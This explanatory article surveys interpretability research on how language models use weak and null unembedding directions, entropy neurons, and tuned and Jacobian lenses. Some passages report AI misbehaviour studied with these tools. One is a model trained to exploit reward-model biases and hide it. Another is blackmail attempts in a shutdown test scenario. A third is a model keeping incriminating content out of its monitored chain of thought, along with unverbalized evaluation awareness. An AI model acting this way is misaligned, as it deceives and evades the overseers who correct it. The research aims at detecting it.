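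Language models also turn some image tokens into sinks of their own, and these do mislead people who read attention maps. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports that the keys of these tokens point in the same direction as the key of the usual text sink. When the researchers removed this alignment in four models without changing the values, the attention returned to the text sink and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. Before this change, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of what the heads copied there, measured by vector length.

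Before the edit, the most-attended image token was never on the object the question was about. Afterwards, it was on that object in 16% to 72% of the images, depending on the model, although the object received no more attention than before. In one test, a program used Qwen3-VL-8B's attention map to choose which part of a picture to enlarge. It missed the relevant object 78% of the time with the original map and 10% with the edited one. Gemma 4 is an exception, because its image sinks have values of ordinary size. The same edit noticeably changed its answers, so its image sinks do contribute to the output.

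## How can a direction that barely moves the logits change the prediction?

In the middle of a network, later layers can read content that the unembedding almost ignores. After the last layer, only the final normalization, the unembedding and the softmax remain, but such content can still affect the output in two ways. It can lengthen the state vector, so that the normalization shrinks all the logits and the model becomes less confident. It can also shift the logits slightly, which matters if the shift affects the few tokens competing for the highest logit.

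### Confidence and the length of the state

In the earlier three-coordinate model, the first two coordinates, after normalization, are the logits of A and B. The state (2, 1, 0) has a root mean square of 1.29. Normalization turns it into (1.55, 0.77, 0), which gives A a probability of 68%. If the last layer adds 6 to the third coordinate, the root mean square rises to 3.70 and the two logits shrink to 0.54 and 0.27. A is still more likely than B, but its probability falls to 57%. Raising the sampling temperature, which divides all logits by the same number, from 1 to 2.9 would have the same effect.

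The normalization responds only to the state's length, so everything in the null directions reaches the output as a single number at each position. If two texts left different content there but that content had the same length, it would affect both predictions in the same way. The effect is also small unless the null part of the state is long. Halving the logits requires a null part 1.7 times as long as the rest of the state, while one a tenth as long as the rest shrinks them by only 0.5%.

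Shrinking all the logits by the same factor cannot change their order. GPT-2 is a small exception because its LayerNorm adds a learned constant vector after rescaling. That vector's contribution to the logits does not shrink, so two tokens with close logits can swap places. Llama's RMSNorm adds no constant, so this swap cannot happen there.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2, called entropy neurons, have large output weights but hardly any effect on the logits. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful. They change the entropy of the prediction while hardly changing which token is most likely. Entropy is −Σ p_t log p_t, summed over all tokens t, and it is highest when the probability is spread evenly.

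Stolfo and colleagues showed how. For each neuron in the last layer, they computed how much of its output vector w lies in the effective null space:

ρ = (length of the part of w in the null space) / (length of w)

In the smallest GPT-2, the six entropy neurons studied write almost exclusively to the last 12 of the 768 singular directions, which were treated as the null space.

They then tested whether these neurons work through the normalization. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, which is the neuron's total effect. To find its direct effect, they did the same but froze the normalization's denominator at its original value. The share of the effect that passes through the normalization is then

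1 − (direct effect / total effect)

In the example above, freezing the denominator at 1.29 would leave A at 68% whatever the third coordinate was, so the share is 100%. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2, the two effects did not differ significantly. For entropy neurons, the share was about 80% in the smallest GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Gemma 2B and two models from Pythia, a family of open research models.

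Training choices seem to influence how much null space a model has. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one trained with dropout and one without. Dropout randomly sets values to zero so that the network learns to store information redundantly. The ten or so smallest singular values were much lower in the model trained with dropout.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. So if post-training changes how confident a model is, the change more likely comes from what activates these neurons, or from other parts of the network.

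### Hedging

The strongest entropy neuron in the smallest GPT-2 lowers the model's confidence. This raises the loss slightly when the model is right and reduces it a lot when the model is confidently wrong. In one web text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow the fragment "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the loss.

The same neuron responds to repetition, which makes models very confident because they can copy the earlier text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average on the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. For short repeated phrases in ordinary web text, it fell by up to 20%.

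The neuron receives information about the repetition from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When the researchers forced the most important of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. That average contains no information about the particular tokens, so the neuron mostly responds to repetition itself.

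Models can also regulate confidence by changing the logits directly through the unembedding. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that do this by pushing the whole prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens.

### GPT-2 without normalization

If entropy neurons depend on the normalization, they should stop working without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025). They replaced the varying denominator of each LayerNorm with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and continued training so the model could adapt.

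Holding any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average value increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalization. The extra training explains part of this change, since holding the neurons fixed also had less effect in a control model with the same extra training that kept its normalization. The version without normalization was overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Yet its loss on web text was only 0.025 higher than the control's, so GPT-2 Medium can predict text almost as well without regulating its confidence this way.

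Freezing the normalization is also a poor approximation for ordinary attention heads. In the smallest GPT-2, Baroni and colleagues removed the heads' outputs from the final state one at a time, recomputed the normalization, and compared the change in the logits with direct logit attribution, which holds the scale fixed. On average, direct logit attribution differed from the true change by 49% of that change's size. The randomly chosen neurons showed no such gap, perhaps because removing a whole head's output changes the length of the state much more than setting one neuron to its average does.

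### "Cup" or "glass"

Xu studied the other route by holding the normalization's scale fixed. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely. A small change in the difference between their logits can change which one ranks first, while a much larger change to the logits of thousands of implausible tokens may not affect the prediction.

Two formulas capture the contrast. Let δ_t be the change in the logit of token t, after subtracting the average change over the vocabulary. The logit distance is

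D = Σ δ_t²

It counts every token equally. To measure the change in the prediction, Xu weights each token by its probability p_t:

F = ½ Σ p_t (δ_t − m)², where m = Σ p_t δ_t

For small changes, F approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%, and a change raises the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowers that of "glass" by 0.5. Then D is 0.5 and F is 0.125, and the probability of "cup" rises to 73%. If the same change is applied to two tokens with almost no probability, D is still 0.5, but F is close to zero and the prediction stays the same.

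Xu tested ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models. Like Cancedda, Xu divided the singular directions into 20 bands of equal size. For each of 1,024 web texts, Xu took the final state after 128 tokens and replaced its content in the bottom band, the weakest 5% of directions, with the average from other texts. For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in random subspaces of the same dimension and rescaled each change to the length of the bottom-band change.

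The bottom-band changes had only 9% to 29% of the logit distance of the random changes. Yet in every model, the bottom-band changes altered the prediction several times as much on average (3.5 times in Qwen3-8B, for example). Depending on the model, they replaced the most probable token in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes.

The effects behind these averages varied widely between texts. Per unit of logit distance, the bottom-band change altered the prediction more than the random changes did in 83% to 93% of texts. Its total effect was larger in only 47% to 68%, because it moved the logits much less. In the typical text, the larger effect per unit and the smaller movement roughly cancelled out. In every model, the tenth of texts with the largest extra loss accounted for at least 63% of the total, and the median text had almost none.

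### Why the weakest directions separate likely tokens

Xu compares the ratio F/D for each band with its value for random changes, and calls the result the consequence spectrum. For most bands, the ratio is within about a factor of two of the random value. It rises steeply over the last few bands, and in the bottom band it is roughly 12 to 38 times the random value.

Small singular values alone do not produce this rise. A change along a single direction v_i moves the logits in proportion to σ_i u_i, where u_i is that direction's pattern of logits. Both D and F contain σ_i², which cancels:

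F/D = ½ Var_p(u_i)

Var_p is the variance across tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so the ratio is high when the likely tokens differ more along a direction than tokens in the whole vocabulary do.

A direction with a small singular value can easily change the prediction, because the singular value combines its effects on every token's logit. Suppose that in a vocabulary of 50,000, a unit step along one direction raises or lowers the logits of only 500 common tokens, each by 1. Its singular value is √500, or about 22. A unit step along another direction raises or lowers every logit by 0.2, which gives a singular value of about 45. The first direction has about half the singular value of the second, but it can change the gap between two common tokens' logits by 2, compared with only 0.4 for the second.

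To check whether real models have such directions, Xu took the difference between the unembedding rows of the two most probable tokens and measured how much of its squared length lies in the bottom band. A random direction would have 5% there, and these differences had several times as much. Most of this excess is a general property of common tokens. Pairs sampled by how often the model predicts each token had 7 to 11 times the share of pairs sampled uniformly from the vocabulary, and the share for the two most probable tokens was a further 29% to 59% higher. This fits Wu, Cui and colleagues' earlier finding that the weakest directions strongly affect the logits of common words.

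As expected from this explanation, the excess loss appeared in texts where more than 5% of the difference between the leading candidates was in the bottom band. It also depended on there being a few strong candidates. When Xu used a temperature of 8 to spread out the predictions, bottom-band changes affected them less than random changes did.

Xu also transplanted bottom-band content between texts, using pairs in which the model's top token for the donor text was its second-ranked token for the recipient text. In nine of the ten models, the transplant closed 15% to 54% of the gap between the two texts in the tokens' relative scores, beyond what random transplants achieved. The result for the tenth, Qwen3-8B, was inconclusive. The shift was no larger than expected from the share of the tokens' difference that lies in the band, so the band seems to hold its share of the ordinary difference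 in scores between words, with no sign of a separate hidden signal.

It is unclear why training would arrange the directions this way. Theoretical work on simpler models suggests that the weights that rule out implausible tokens keep growing during training, while those that set the odds among plausible tokens level off. The directions that distinguish among plausible tokens would then end up with small singular values. Xu's results are consistent with this last prediction, but they do not show that the strongest directions mainly rule out implausible tokens.

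### Null directions and weak directions

The findings about entropy neurons and the bottom band are compatible because they concern different directions. The 12 directions that Stolfo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 have singular values close to zero. The singular values of the bottom band in Xu's models are much less extreme, typically about 56% to 64% of the overall root-mean-square level, and they continue smoothly from those of the band above.

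Only the two Qwen models have directions with almost no effect on the logits when the normalization is frozen, two in one model and three in the other. These directions accounted for about 40% of the squared length of the bottom-band changes. When Xu left them out, the effect on the prediction in Qwen3-8B rose from 3.5 to 7.7 times that of random changes, so the excess comes from the remaining directions, which affect the logits weakly. The excess also does not depend on freezing the normalization. When Xu let the scale adjust, the bottom band still changed the prediction more than random changes did in every model.

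Xu found no near-zero directions in the Pythia models, which may be why so little of the effect of Pythia's entropy neurons passes through the normalization. A neuron that writes into Pythia's weakest directions still changes the logits, and according to Xu's results, it tends to change those of the likely tokens.

Entropy neurons can change a model's answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models a false statement followed by the beginning of the same sentence, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Microsoft's Phi-1.5 answered "English", but it answered "Japanese" when the researchers held 12 entropy neurons at their average activation. Such interventions changed whether the model gave the remembered answer, the copied one or something else in only 1.0% of prompts for Phi-1.5 and 0.5% for Llama 3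 8B. In both models, though, almost all of 100 random sets of neurons had a smaller effect. The evidence was weaker for Mistral 7B and a Pythia model.

Llama's normalization adds no constant, so rescaling its logits cannot change which token comes first, apart from rounding errors. The changed answers must therefore come from the neurons' direct effect on the logits. That effect can be large. When Tighidet and colleagues set each of the same neurons to three standard deviations above its average, or to its highest observed value if that was lower, 99.5% of Llama's answers changed type.

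The label "null space" is therefore somewhat misleading. Tighidet and colleagues used 96 directions for Llama 3 8B and 40 for the smallest GPT-2, where Stolfo and colleagues had used 12. Tighidet's group says the space starts where the singular values drop sharply, but in four of their five models it is exactly 2.34% of the dimensions, which looks more like a fixed proportion.

### What "barely affects the logits" means

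At the final layer, a truly null direction cannot favour one token over another, apart from the small exception for LayerNorm's constant. It can only make the model more or less confident. A weak direction moves the logits little in total across the vocabulary, but it may still decide between the two leading tokens. We cannot tell from its singular value whether it will, because that depends on the text.

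Tests that measure only rankings or accuracy can miss this effect. Xu repeated the ranking test by Hu and colleagues with different texts and scoring. After the weakest directions were removed, the original top token of Llama-3.1-8B stayed first in only 47% of cases, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length. Xu also cites *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025), which found that removing the smallest 5% to 15% of singular values changed task accuracy little. Accuracy changes only when a right answer becomes wrong or the reverse, so it can stay the same while many probabilities shift.

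Ranking directions by singular value also fails to show which ones a model can do without. Removing the weakest 20% of directions moved the logits less than removing random directions did, but increased the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 more. Still, strong directions usually matter more in total. In nine of the ten models, removing the strongest 5% raised the loss at least as much as removing the weakest 5%.

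The logit lens applies the whole unembedding to the whole state, so it includes the weak directions. At the final layer, its reading is the model's output, so the probabilities already include any effect of those directions. People explain that output wrongly when they discard the weak directions or judge a component by how far it moves the logits.

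## How much ordinary computation lies off the output directions?

In the middle layers of a network, the logit lens misses far more than the dark subspace contains, because those layers represent much of their content in different coordinates from the ones the unembedding uses. Corrected lenses translate a state into the unembedding's coordinates before decoding it. The content they recover gives a rough idea of how much the plain lens misses, though they also miss some ordinary computation.

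### A learned translation for each layer

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It inserts a trained map before the model's closing steps:

tuned(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm((I + A_ℓ) h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and each layer ℓ has its own matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ. Training adjusts both to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output on a large sample of text. If both are zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

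*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarizes the evidence behind this design. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariances of states differ more between layers that are farther apart, so the directions along which states vary most change with depth. The logit lens was also biased towards certain tokens and unreliable in early layers.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained such maps for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In two of the 32-billion-parameter models, the map's top prediction after the first layer matched the model's final prediction at about 20% of positions, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. The logit lens recovered almost nothing until the last part of the network. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that predictive information is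 present from the earliest layers but misaligned with the unembedding.

After one layer, though, a state still encodes little more than the token at its position, and that token alone is often sufficient to guess the next one. A map trained on 226 million tokens can learn that "States" often follows "United", so the prediction may come from the map rather than from the model's computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an extreme case in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. A constant guess could hardly be right 20% of the time, so the maps for Qwen and OLMo presumably do use the state, but perhaps only to identify the current token.

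Lombardo and colleagues ranked directions by how strongly A_ℓ corrects them and distinguished three phases in how the leading directions change from layer to layer. In the first, which takes up about 20% of the layers on average, the eventual prediction becomes the leading candidate at 35% of positions. The next 59% of the layers narrow down the candidates, and only the last 21% put the prediction into a form that matches the unembedding. The extra layers in deeper models mainly lengthen the middle phase, so the number of layers that the logit lens reads poorly grows with depth.

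### Writing at right angles to the answer

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) asks why the middle layers keep their content away from the output. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models with 125 million parameters each, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and analysed the five that trained successfully. For each attention and MLP block, Oskin projected the output onto the vocabulary, as in direct logit attribution, and measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final logits. An angle of 0° means the block pushes straight towards the final prediction, and 90° means it pushes neither towards nor away from it.

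The angle for attention stayed between 75° and 96° in every layer. The angle for the MLPs stayed near 85° until the last four layers, then fell to about 55°. In the logit lens, the final prediction ranked first and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average, but at 39% of positions it did not rank first for good until the last layer.

Angles near 90° are unremarkable in themselves, because unrelated vectors with many coordinates are almost always nearly perpendicular. Oskin's explanation is that attention averages values from many positions, which would blur together the positions' next-token predictions if the values carried them. To test this, Oskin rotated each head's value vectors slightly towards the output directions and compared the increase in loss with that from random rotations of the same size. In a control, each position kept its own rotated value instead of receiving an average over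 positions.

| Rotation | Damage relative to a random rotation | Same, without mixing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 64 times | 1.05 times |
| 20° | 84 times | 1.14 times |

At 40° the ratio with mixing fell to 16, because a rotation that large does severe damage in any direction.

The contrast between the columns is good evidence that mixing causes the damage, but the control has a weakness. A model whose attention does not mix tokens presumably already predicts text badly, so any further damage from a rotation would be harder to see. The result also explains only why attention writes outside the output directions. MLPs do not mix tokens, and Oskin suggests that they write in the same place because the content they build on is already there.

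### Perpendicular is not invisible

A block's output can be at right angles to the answer and still be visible to the logit lens, because it can change the logits of other tokens. The measured angles therefore do not show that such content lies in a subspace that the unembedding discards, which is how Oskin describes it. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the final logits are (2, −1, −1), which favour A. A block that contributes (0, 3, −3) is at 90° to them, since the dot product is 0 − 3 + 3 = 0. But the logit lens, applied to that contribution alone, gives B a probability of 95%.

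Oskin's analysis indicates that much of the perpendicular content is of this kind, because the perpendicular parts of different blocks promote different tokens and largely cancel by the last layer. The size of the null space also supports this. The smallest GPT-2 has the same number of dimensions as Oskin's models but only about a dozen effective null directions, while the states in the first half of Oskin's models spread over about 25 dimensions.

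That last figure is a participation ratio, which measures how evenly the states vary across directions. If λ_1 to λ_d are the variances along the principal directions of the states, then

participation ratio = (λ_1 + … + λ_d)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_d²)

The ratio is 10 when ten variances are equal and all others are zero, and it is close to 1 when one variance is much larger than the rest combined.

Oskin also trained models with a penalty that pushed the projected state at every layer towards the final logits. The participation ratio fell from about 25 to 14, but results on standard tests barely changed. Perplexity was 19.5 instead of 19.2, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 25.8% instead of 26.6%, and the score on a grammar test was about the same. All three results were within the range of the ordinary models.

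The forced models worked very differently internally. On average, the MLPs together added 9,103 to the logit of the final answer, and attention subtracted 8,113. A logit lens would show the answer at every layer of such a model, but it would not show these large opposing contributions.

It is unclear whether the lost dimensions matter. When Oskin inserted a fixed rotation halfway through the network, the participation ratio rose to 54, but the model did not improve. The result also doesn't show that every model can move its content to the output directions without performing worse. Only 6 of the 15 runs with the first penalty produced a usable model, and a different penalty, which required every layer to reproduce the whole output distribution, raised perplexity from 19 to as much as 28.

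All these models are small, and no one has repeated the rotation experiment on a large one. The answer's late arrival seems to hold more generally, since Lombardo and colleagues found it in models up to 250 times larger.

### The Jacobian lens

If middle layers use other coordinates, a lens has to account for how the rest of the network translates them. Oskin found that the directions that represent concepts rotate by about 29° from one layer to the next, mostly together. A single rotation, fitted to ordinary text, predicted their new positions with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 when assuming no rotation. So a single matrix for each layer might undo much of the change.

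In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published a way to compute such a matrix from the model itself, without training it to predict anything. Their Jacobian lens takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer ℓ and a position t.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each coordinate of the state there would change each coordinate of the final-layer state, both at t and at every later position t′. For each pair of positions, these rates of change form a square matrix, the Jacobian.
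3. Average the Jacobians over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix for the layer, J_ℓ.
4. To read a state, multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the final normalization, the unembedding and the softmax.

In symbols,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all texts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The two lenses therefore agree in the last few layers, where little computation remains.

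The earlier three-coordinate model shows what the matrix adds. There, the logit lens cannot tell (1, 0.8, 3) from (1, 0.8, −3), but a later layer adds half of the third coordinate to the second. The Jacobian of this step is

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| New first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New second | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| New third | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the two states by this matrix gives (1, 2.3, 3) and (1, −0.7, −3), which are the final states. The Jacobian lens therefore gives B 64% in the first case and A 71% in the second, matching the model's final output. It can recover content from a null direction of the unembedding if later layers usually move that content into directions that the unembedding reads.

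Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens lists words that a state makes the model more likely to output, whether next or later. The tuned lens is trained to predict the next token and can use anything that helps, including information that merely correlates with the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a question whose answer was "red" and which required the model to identify Mars first. In successive layers, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the network's depth onwards.

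If a layer's inputs were Gaussian, the best linear prediction of its output would use the same matrix as its average Jacobian, so the two approaches would coincide. Real states are not Gaussian. In Oskin's models, the two matrices for a layer had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 on real states, compared with 0.98 on artificial Gaussian states with the same mean and covariance. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses the same identity to explain why the Jacobian lens fails in early layers, where many nonlinear steps remain.

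| Lens | Map before the unembedding | How researchers obtain it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | No fitting | Gibberish in early and many middle layers |
| Tuned lens | (I + A_ℓ) h + b_ℓ | Training to match the final output | Skips ahead to the answer |
| Jacobian lens | J_ℓ h | Averaging rates of change over texts | Noise in roughly the first third of the layers |

### Unspoken steps in Claude

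Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In its middle layers, the Jacobian lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the text nor the answer. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that belongs to one token, called a J-lens vector. To test whether the model uses the "spider" content, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the state's components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged, which changed the answer to 6.

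When repeated on 50 questions of the same kind, the swap produced the matching answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, so the model seems to use the concept to work out the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap works only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8".

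Arithmetic gives a longer chain. While Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, in successively later layers.

The logit lens often finds the same intermediate steps as the Jacobian lens, but a little later in the network. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using a similar text about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appeared in the Jacobian lens at layer 21, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) searched Minerva-7B for tokens that the model suppressed in its output. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens detected these tokens for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21. The difference was smaller in every other part of the network.

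In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens had a modest advantage over the logit lens on factual questions with an unspoken step. Its advantage was substantial on questions in other languages, the order of operations in arithmetic, planned rhymes and typing errors. One test used a model that had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this. At the start of the model's replies, even to "What is 17 times 23?", the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 tokens, while the logit lens showed none of the relevant content.

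The lens also showed assessments that Sonnet 4.5 did not state. In a test where an AI assistant about to be shut down finds material for blackmail, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens output while the model was still reading. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Removing the vectors may also have stopped the model from writing such words in its reasoning, which alone could have changed its behaviour.

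### Less than a tenth of the variance

At any one position, only about 25 J-lens vectors are active beyond what random directions would match. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states formed by adding a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with nonnegative weights. The J-space plays a distinct role between roughly 38% and 92% of the network's depth. Even in those layers, the J-space part of a state accounts for at most 10% of the variance beyond a random control.

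The other 90% of the variance does not lie in a fixed set of directions like the dark subspace, because the J-lens vectors together span most of the residual stream in these layers. Nearly any direction can be part of the J-space, depending on which few vectors are active. As *J-Space* points out, a share of variance is also neither a share of dimensions nor an amount of information. When the researchers used sparse autoencoders to examine features outside the J-space, they mostly found syntax and other low-level bookkeeping.

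The small readable part nevertheless has most of the effect on answers that need an unspoken step. For each such step, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation without the lens, by averaging the states from prompts that imply the same concept. Swapping the J-space part of this representation, which held 10% to 15% of the variance, changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, or 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

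They also suppressed the J-space as a whole in Sonnet 4.5 by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to say. Even with the widest band, the model did almost as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding answers in a passage, picking the odd word out, and judging sentiment and grammar. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia questions, sonnets and a simple cipher fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken step dropped close to zero. Suppression hurt performance on school-level maths problems much less when the model could write out its steps.

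Gurnee and colleagues see this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning, but the format of the tasks may explain part of it. Most of the tasks the model could still do involve choosing an option or copying a phrase, while most of those it failed require it to produce its own answer. For instance, trivia and multiple-choice knowledge questions both test recall, but only the trivia score collapsed.

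### Counting without number words

Two further experiments avoid this problem by testing different uses of the same information. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages. The model must therefore represent the language in at least one other form that the swap left intact and that is enough for continuing the text.

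In the second experiment, the model had to continue text with lines of limited width. To break lines in the right place, it had to track the number of characters in each line. It broke them at roughly the right column, yet no numbers appeared in the lens at any position. Replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

When the researchers asked for the length of a line in the same passage, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the model answered 46. With the swap, it answered 65. It also answered correctly when they asked only for the first letter of the count, and the swap changed this answer from F to S. Eleven passages gave similar results.

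The model counted in every case, but the count appeared as a number only when a question required it. This is the clearest evidence that ordinary, useful computation can run without leaving anything a corrected lens can read. The lens otherwise missed the count because the model did not hold it in the form that leads to saying a number, not because there was no word for it.

### Reviews and replications

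Anthropic released code for the lens and an interactive demonstration on open-weight models, and invited outside experts to comment. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues mostly discuss what the findings mean for theories of consciousness, while the commentary by interpretability researcher Neel Nanda includes a replication.

Nanda's team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted to only 25 texts. Nanda finds the evidence from swaps convincing, especially for arithmetic and planned rhymes, and thinks it shows that models store intermediate results in a shared format. Nanda thinks the J-lens vectors only approximate that format, since there is no reason for concepts to match tokens one to one, and therefore recommends the lens for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but is more doubtful about using it to confirm them. Nanda also notes that versions of the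 lens restricted to a single position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in Anthropic's tests, so much of the measured improvement may come from looking ahead to later tokens, and less from translating coordinates.

An attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on the two smallest versions of GPT-2 failed. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers of the smaller model and in 22 of 23 layers of the larger one. This is consistent with the results for Claude, where the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the next token. But in GPT-2 it was also worse at predicting the following five tokens, which it should be good at. Neither comparison tested for unspoken intermediate steps, and models this small may not have many.

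With only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ kept, the Jacobian lens scored better than the logit lens in 7 of the smaller model's 11 layers. However, its top token across 60 prompts was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to two of GPT-2's coordinates with massive activations. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens that always lists them can score well on rank without using any information from the state.

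States at the start of a text seem to distort the fitting too. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each text out of the average improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, although the logit lens still did far better. Nanda's team skipped the first four tokens because their vectors are long. But Gurnee and colleagues found that leaving out the first several tokens didn't meaningfully improve results on Sonnet 4.5, so the problem may depend on the model.

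Results also depend on which words people look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict when a specially trained model would produce a marker associated with recognizing a test. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, Anthropic's word-scoring method reached a median of 0.531 across four sets of prompts. A score based on a longer word list reached 0.717.

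### What remains unread after the correction

The lens still ranks only single tokens, so in the blackmail test it could show the central idea only as "black", the first piece of "blackmail". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the states that precede each one. It handled words of one to four tokens about equally well. However, researchers have to choose the words in advance, and like the tuned lens, the variant sometimes shows the answer instead of the steps before it.

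A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct answer or a confused one. The Jacobian lens mostly returns noise in the first third of the network, and nobody knows whether those layers contain no concepts or the lens fails to detect them.

Averaging over texts creates a less obvious gap in what the Jacobian lens can detect. Suppose the later layer in the three-coordinate model adds half of the third coordinate to the second in half of all texts, and subtracts it in the other half. The average effect is zero, so J_ℓ is the identity matrix and the Jacobian lens gives the same result as the logit lens. Both give A a probability of 53% whether the third coordinate is 3 or −3, even though that coordinate determines which token is most likely in every text.

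Directions that steer attention probably behave like this. Changing where a head attends affects the output through whatever is at the new position, which differs from text to text. If the dark content that Kuleshova and colleagues studied works by directing heads, as they suspect, an average over a thousand texts would retain little of it. Gurnee and colleagues also computed a version of the lens with all attention patterns held fixed, which excludes this effect. It found intermediate steps about as well as the standard version, so including changes in where heads attend seems to add little to the standard lens.

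## Can a model reason in unwritten steps, and can the steps be read?

When Sonnet 4.5 worked out "spider" on the way to the answer 8, the word appeared in the Jacobian lens but not in the text. Someone who reads a model's internal states could therefore find a step that is missing from its writing, unless the step is in directions that no lens shows.

The difference matters because much of today's oversight depends on text. OpenAI monitors the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this monitoring has become less reliable because Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If important steps stop appearing in the text, monitors will have to look for them in the model's internal states. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer,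 Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested whether the logit lens can find these steps when the only text between a question and its answer is a row of dots.

### Why layers limit unwritten steps

Within a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers, even when attention carries it to a later position. A head in layer 41 reads what the earlier positions held after layer 40. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of computation from the question to the next token can therefore pass through at most 60 layers.

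Writing a token removes this limit. The token enters the bottom layer at the next position, so a result that took 60 layers to compute can become the starting point for 60 more.

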